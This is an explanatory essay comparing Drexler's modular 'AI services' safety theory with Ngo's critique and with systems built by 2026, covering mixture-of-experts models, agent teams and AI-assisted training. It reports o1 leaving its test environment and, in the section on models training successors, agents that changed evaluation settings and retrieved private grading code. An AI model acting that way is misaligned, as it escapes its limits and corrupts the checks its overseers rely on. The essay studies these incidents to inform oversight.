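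In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the stronger claim that training AI to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. Their examples include o1, an OpenAI model that got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

Drexler expected training to have the opposite effect. Training a system hard for a limited task should remove anything that doesn't help with the task, so its components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". But o1 left the test environment because that helped with its task. Strong training can remove distractions and still encourage a shortcut that nobody thought to forbid, so a task has limits only if its developers manage to enforce them.

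### Ngo on tasks that don't divide

The researcher Richard Ngo discussed the theory with Drexler several times before writing *Comments on CAIS* in 2019. Ngo finds part of the prediction plausible. A program might learn from court documents to do most of a lawyer's work without understanding law as a lawyer does. If the same happened in other professions, AI services could replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system.

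But Ngo thinks Drexler faces a dilemma, because more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

Many tasks are difficult to divide. To write the essay, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote, and draw on a wide range of other knowledge. It is hard to see how one service could form that impression and pass it to another to do the writing. Ngo says a general AI might still have modules, but people may be unable to specify them or understand what passes between them. If any part that does useful work counts as a service, then the human brain is also a collection of services, so describing an AI that way gives no information about its safety.

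Different tasks also need many of the same abilities. People use largely the same ones to practise law, write software and run a business, so one system with those abilities might cost less than many services that each had their own set. It could also pick up a new task quickly, because nobody would have to train a new service first.

Drexler replies that services can share capabilities. A mathematics service could help a physics service, and a company could use the same language component in hundreds of products. This works well when one system can send another a clear query and get a clear answer, but less well for something like Ngo's overall impression, which changed with every paragraph.

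Someone or something also has to choose and combine the services for each new task. Ngo suspects that a system able to do this for any task would need broad knowledge of the world and the ability to carry out long plans. Such a system could itself be an AGI agent that uses the services as tools. Drexler treats coordination as another service, which other services can provide together. Whether that is enough depends on how well several limited planners perform together compared with a single planner that can consider everything at once.

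Ngo also points to humans, the one known example of general intelligence, who learned by interacting freely with the world. Many researchers hope to get similar results by training RL agents in simulated worlds. Drexler concedes that AI may need this kind of experience to become good at learning in general, and that it brings special risks. But he thinks a system could learn human skills without human ambitions, and developers could then use those skills for limited tasks.

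Ngo and Drexler agree on one danger. If a company found that its chief executive no longer improved on the AI's advice, it might hand the decisions to the system and tell it to maximise shareholder value. This would give a collection of services the kind of open-ended goal that Drexler's theory otherwise leaves out. Ngo reports that Drexler considers this danger more relevant than other threats.

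### End-to-end training

Ngo argues largely from the success of end-to-end training, in which a single network learns a whole task from raw input to final output. Early image recognition programs looked for edges and shapes that researchers had chosen by hand. Networks that learned their own features outperformed them, and much the same happened in translation. So even if modular systems come first because they need less data and computing, unified ones could still replace them later.

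Drexler mainly replies that a general system has no single task to learn. Driving a car, making conversation and doing AI research have different inputs, outputs and measures of success. He doubts that training one undifferentiated network on all of them would be efficient, and points out that in 2017 researchers were struggling to transfer skills even between similar games.

He also thinks a unified agent only looks simpler. It must contain all the abilities of a full range of services and some way to coordinate them. This is a good argument against the claim that an AGI agent would be easier to build. But a system that is harder to build can still work better, which would give companies a reason to build it.

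The claim that there is no single task to learn was a prediction about how AI would develop, and language models have made it look doubtful. Predicting the next word is one task with one measure of success, yet it requires some knowledge of almost everything people write about. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later, makes the related criticism that the report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses.

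### Prediction and recommendation

Drexler describes his theory as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". He predicts that AI development will continue to produce services, which could reach superhuman ability across almost every task before anyone builds an AGI agent. He also recommends that developers deliberately keep to this path, arguing that it is safer.

Drexler considers it fortunate that safety advice matches what engineers already do, such as giving each component a clear purpose and testing it before release. This makes the advice easier to follow. If services are also as capable as a unified agent, engineers can follow it without giving up capability.

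Drexler's prediction is less definite than it first appears. He often writes that something "will (or readily could)" happen, which covers both what he expects and what developers would be able to choose. He also says there is no sharp line between safe services and a dangerous agent, since someone could use the services to build the agent. The prediction is most definite about whether the services or the agent would come first.

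Evidence against the prediction would not refute the recommendation. If companies build unified agents because they work better, modular systems might still be easier to test and control. Ngo expects unified agents to outcompete modular systems eventually, but he thinks that if both kinds of system existed, Drexler's would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe. He values the theory more as a research programme on the safety of modular systems than as a forecast.

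The recommendation would become much harder to follow, though. A company that kept to modular systems would give up performance and could lose customers to one that didn't. Governments or the companies would have to agree on limits and enforce them, and Ngo doubts that people are good enough at that kind of cooperation to rely on it.

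## How modular the systems built so far are

The systems AI companies had built by the end of 2026 only partly fit Drexler's prediction. A single language model now does many jobs that once needed separate networks. Most of the structure is around the model, in tools, scaffolds and teams of agents. The agents in a team are often copies of one model rather than separately trained components.

### Translation

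Drexler used machine translation as an example of a service that could become superhuman and still be safe. In 2019 it was also a specialised service: companies trained networks on sentences paired with their translations, and those networks only translated. Drexler expected future translators to draw on broad knowledge of the world, and suggested that they could include modules trained on different, overlapping subjects.

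Language models have broad knowledge, but they aren't specialised translators. They learn to translate as a by-product of predicting text in many languages, and the same weights also write code and answer medical questions. In 2024, human judges at WMT, an annual translation contest, ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model, at or near the top in nine of 11 language pairs.

Developers now often build specialised translation models from general ones. Tencent made Hunyuan-MT by taking a general language model with 7 billion parameters and training it further on translation, including with RL. In 2025 it ranked first in 30 of 31 language pairs on WMT's automatic scores. Those scores may overstate its quality, because the RL rewarded translations that a similar automatic scorer rated highly. Still, a small specialised model can compete with much larger general models, and it costs less to run.

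Drexler expected developers to build broad systems by combining narrow components, but developers of translation systems now start with a broad system and narrow it.

His claim about safety has held up better. A company can still limit a general model to one task, for example by selling a service that takes in a text and returns only a translation. But that limit now depends on the instructions and software around the model. Older translation networks could only translate, whereas a general model may obey a command hidden in the text it is translating.

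### Experts inside a model

Many frontier models are modular in a limited sense, because they use a design called a mixture of experts. An ordinary Transformer passes every token through the same blocks of neurons. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small network called a router picks a few of them for each token. *Understanding AI* gives the example of a model with 1 trillion parameters that uses only 32 billion, about 3 per cent, for each token. Such a model can store as much knowledge as a very large network and run about as fast as a much smaller one.

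If x is the model's internal representation of a token, the output of a mixture-of-experts layer is

y = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives it, and the sum covers only the chosen experts. Suppose a layer has four experts, the router scores them 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0, and the layer uses the top two. Applying softmax to those two scores gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The other two experts do no work on this token.

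Experts rarely divide the work by subject, with one handling chemistry and another French. Such a division would be good evidence for Drexler. Mistral examined its Mixtral model in 2024 and found that the router sent biology abstracts and philosophy papers to much the same experts. The router responded more to the form of the text, such as the indentation in program code. In *ST-MoE* (2022), Zoph, Bello and other Google researchers found some experts that specialised in punctuation, verbs or proper names.

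Training a mixture-of-experts model doesn't reward the experts for dividing the work in ways people would recognise. The router and the experts learn together to predict text, and developers usually add a penalty that makes the router spread tokens fairly evenly. Each layer also has its own experts, so a token passes through a different combination at every layer. No expert produces an answer by itself, so an engineer can't take out a translation expert and test it.

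Developers can train experts separately. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released FlexOlmo, a mixture-of-experts model that lets several organisations each train an expert on their own private data, starting from a shared public model. FlexOlmo's experts are much closer to Drexler's components, because people know where each one came from and an organisation can later withdraw its own. FlexOlmo shows that modular networks are possible, but ordinary training doesn't produce them.

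### Tools, scaffolds and teams

The software around a language model fits Drexler's description more closely. A coding agent may use a search tool, a compiler and a set of tests, and engineers can check or replace each of these without retraining the model. The scaffold is also separate from the model, and Weco's AIDE² improved an agent by rewriting its scaffold without changing the model.

Teams of agents have become part of ordinary research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Before June, agents ran for less time in total than people worked. More researchers were also running four or more agents at once, counting subagents started by other agents. The running times don't measure how much useful work the agents did.

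Copies of one model can take different roles, with one planning, another writing code and a third checking it. Such a team is modular in its organisation but not in its training. The 16 agents that Liu and colleagues used to search for linear attention designs had different briefings and notes, but all ran GPT-6 Astra. An engineer could rewrite one agent's briefing without touching the others, but retraining the model would change all 16 at once, and a weakness in it would affect them all.

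Other multi-agent systems combine models that were trained differently. *Controlling Performance and Budget of a Centralized Multi-agent LLM System* (2025) used RL to teach a 7-billion-parameter controller when to consult o3, a stronger model from OpenAI. When told it could spend freely, the controller beat o3 alone on three of four datasets and matched it on the fourth, partly by rephrasing the questions. When told to save money, it mostly worked alone and still did better on all four than it had before training. RL trained the controller for a particular job and left o3's weights unchanged. Faraday, the small research agent that directs GPT-5.5, is modular in the same way.

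### One agent or several

Teams of agents often do better than single agents simply because they use more computing. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that advantage by giving single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and overall budget. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure.

The study tested four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a program joins their answers. A centralised team has a lead agent that hands out work and checks it. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with each other, and a hybrid team has both a leader and direct contact between members. The table compares the best and worst kinds of team with a single agent on five of the six benchmarks.

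| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

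The percentages for teams are relative changes, so +81 per cent in financial analysis means the success rate rose from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks, independent teams did 2 per cent better than a single agent and centralised teams did 19 per cent worse. Across all the results, teams did 0.3 per cent worse on average.

Teams did well when the work could be divided into independent parts. In a merger analysis, for example, one agent could read the regulatory news, another the company filings, and a third could look at the effect on operations. The leader then combined their findings.

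In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. A single agent could make a stone wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the crafting needed doing, because looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The team spent much of its budget on messages about the task.

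Adding agents also tended to lower performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. Kim and colleagues consider this their most robust result. It suggests that teams will become less useful on any given task as models improve, which is evidence against future systems being modular. But people also give better models harder tasks, and a single agent may at first solve less than 45 per cent of those.

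One result supports Drexler's idea that separate systems can check each other. Teams whose members checked one another's work made 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors than single agents. Teams whose members worked independently, without such checks, made 4.6 per cent more.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason for expecting single agents to do well. Let Y be the right answer, C everything an agent has read, and M the message it writes for a colleague. The message can't contain more information about the answer than the material it came from:

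I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

Here, I is the amount of information one quantity gives about another. A single agent keeps all of C, while another agent that receives only M may lack important information. On questions that require linking several facts, Tran and Kiela found that single agents matched or beat teams when both were allowed the same number of reasoning tokens.

The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of what it has read. Real models can lose track of details in a long text, in which case a short message may help more than the full record. AIDE²'s final agent, for example, worked from a brief summary instead of the whole history of its search. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when a single agent uses its context badly, or when the team uses more computing power.

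Equal budgets aren't always what matters in practice, since a company in a hurry may pay more if ten agents finish sooner than one. But coordination overhead rises quickly with team size. Kim's team fitted a curve to its results and predicted that ten agents would take about 157 turns on a task that takes a single agent seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), named after a classic book about why adding programmers can delay a project, notes that few studies have examined team size, coordination overhead and performance together.

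Kim's comparison has two weaknesses as a test of Drexler's theory. The budgets may not have been equal, since Kim also reports that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance. That would favour teams, so it doesn't explain their poor average. More importantly, nobody had trained the agents as specialists. Most teams used models from a single family that differed at most in size and instructions, and the few teams that mixed families still used general models. The experiment tested whether dividing the work helps, but it provides little evidence about whether separately trained components would do better than one general model.

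### When a model helps to train its successor

Drexler treated the developers, the RL system and the trained agent as separate. In 2019, people did nearly all of the developers' work, but language models now do some of the work at all three levels.

AI models write training material. According to *When AI starts writing itself*, from the news site Transformer, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said in 2025 that GPT-5 foreshadowed a loop in which each model helps to generate data for the next. Models also grade other models' work, and GPT-5.5 supplied the rewards that trained Faraday. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code and reviews every proposed change to it. The company tested this review on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website.

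Models have also developed training methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes an Anthropic project in which Claude agents studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents tried to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. Anthropic adds that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it sells.

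In most of this work, the levels are separate pieces of software. A finished model writes the tasks or grades the answers, and a training program changes the weights of a different model. Engineers can record what each does and replace the grader without replacing the agent. SEAL comes closer to merging the levels, because the model that writes the training data also learns from it.

The levels are less independent, though, when one family of models fills all of them. If Claude tends to overlook a certain kind of bug, it might write training code with that bug, miss it in review, and then give high marks to a successor that makes the same mistake. Epoch AI's finding that models prefer their own work to better work by people makes this more plausible. Drexler's case for safety relied on using different systems as checks, and several copies of Claude are a weaker check than several unrelated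 models.

An agent may also interfere with the system that trains or tests it. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), on 19 July 2026 five agents ran commands on the company's research computers by building on other agents' work. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. In Drexler's scheme, a trained agent has no access to the machinery that scores it. OpenAI's system had this separation, but it was too weak to keep the agents out.

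The separation still let OpenAI stop one part of its research without stopping the rest. OpenAI says it shut down the container service, which supplied the training environments, on 20 July and later restored it with many more restrictions. It also paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it restricted one class of model, Astra, to more secure environments, and other models used most of the freed computing power.

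People have kept most of the decisions about what to build. At OpenAI, high-level planning accounts for a tiny share of what coding agents write, and people still decide which results to pursue and whether to release a model. Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. But people can make these decisions well only if they understand the work, and the AI Security Institute warns that as AI does more of that work, each generation of models has more influence on the next.

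### Drexler's reassessment

Drexler revisited his 2019 report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He thought its general account of how AI develops still fitted the facts well, although language models were unlike anything he had expected. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but one general technology was providing translation, programming help and medical answers.

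He responded that general ability makes specialisation easier. Developers can adapt a language model to a job with extra training or just a prompt, and the adapted model may be cheaper and more reliable than the original. This response is consistent with the 2019 report, but it makes the theory much harder to refute, because almost any use of a general model counts as a service. If a service is only a role that a model fills, finding many services is weak evidence that AI is modular.

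Drexler conceded more about general agents, which he had argued would be more complicated to build than collections of services. He wrote that language models weakened this argument significantly but not decisively, and that general agents might be easier to achieve than he had thought. He also noted that a model without goals of its own could readily play the role of an agent with goals.

He found it reassuring that language models had learned a great deal about the world from text, without having to act in it. Developers might therefore need less of the broad RL in human-like environments that he considered risky, and could use RL for particular tasks instead. Companies have since greatly expanded RL. They still train on particular tasks, but they now train a single policy on thousands of them, so the result may be closer to what worried him than the individual tasks suggest.

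Drexler also predicted in 2023 that the best general systems would use several models, even for language tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in 2025, with a router that sent easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower reasoning model. This only weakly supports modularity, because both models were general and the router divided the work mainly by difficulty rather than by subject.

Drexler's claim that AI can speed up its own development without any system redesigning itself has held up better than the rest of his theory. Companies improve their models through a process involving many people, tools and fixed model versions. Someone who expects a self-improving agent could reply that this process is only at an early stage. General models are taking over more of the steps, and if one model eventually did them all, the process would look much more like the agent that Yudkowsky and Bostrom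 described.

His expectation that broad ability would come from many specialised networks has failed for work with language and code. It has done better in chip design and biology, where Google still uses AlphaChip to lay out its chips and biologists use AlphaFold, a specialised network, to predict the shapes of proteins. Language models also rely on tools for much of what they do, which a defender of the theory could cite as support. But the model usually chooses the tools and how to use their results, so the broadest abilities are in one component.

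It is still unclear whether modular systems can compete as models improve. Kim's results suggest that a better model benefits less from working in a team, and a company that maintains one general model avoids the cost of training many specialists. But small specialists are cheap to run, and teams that check their own work make fewer errors. Those advantages could matter more as agents take on longer projects, where an early mistake can waste days of computing.
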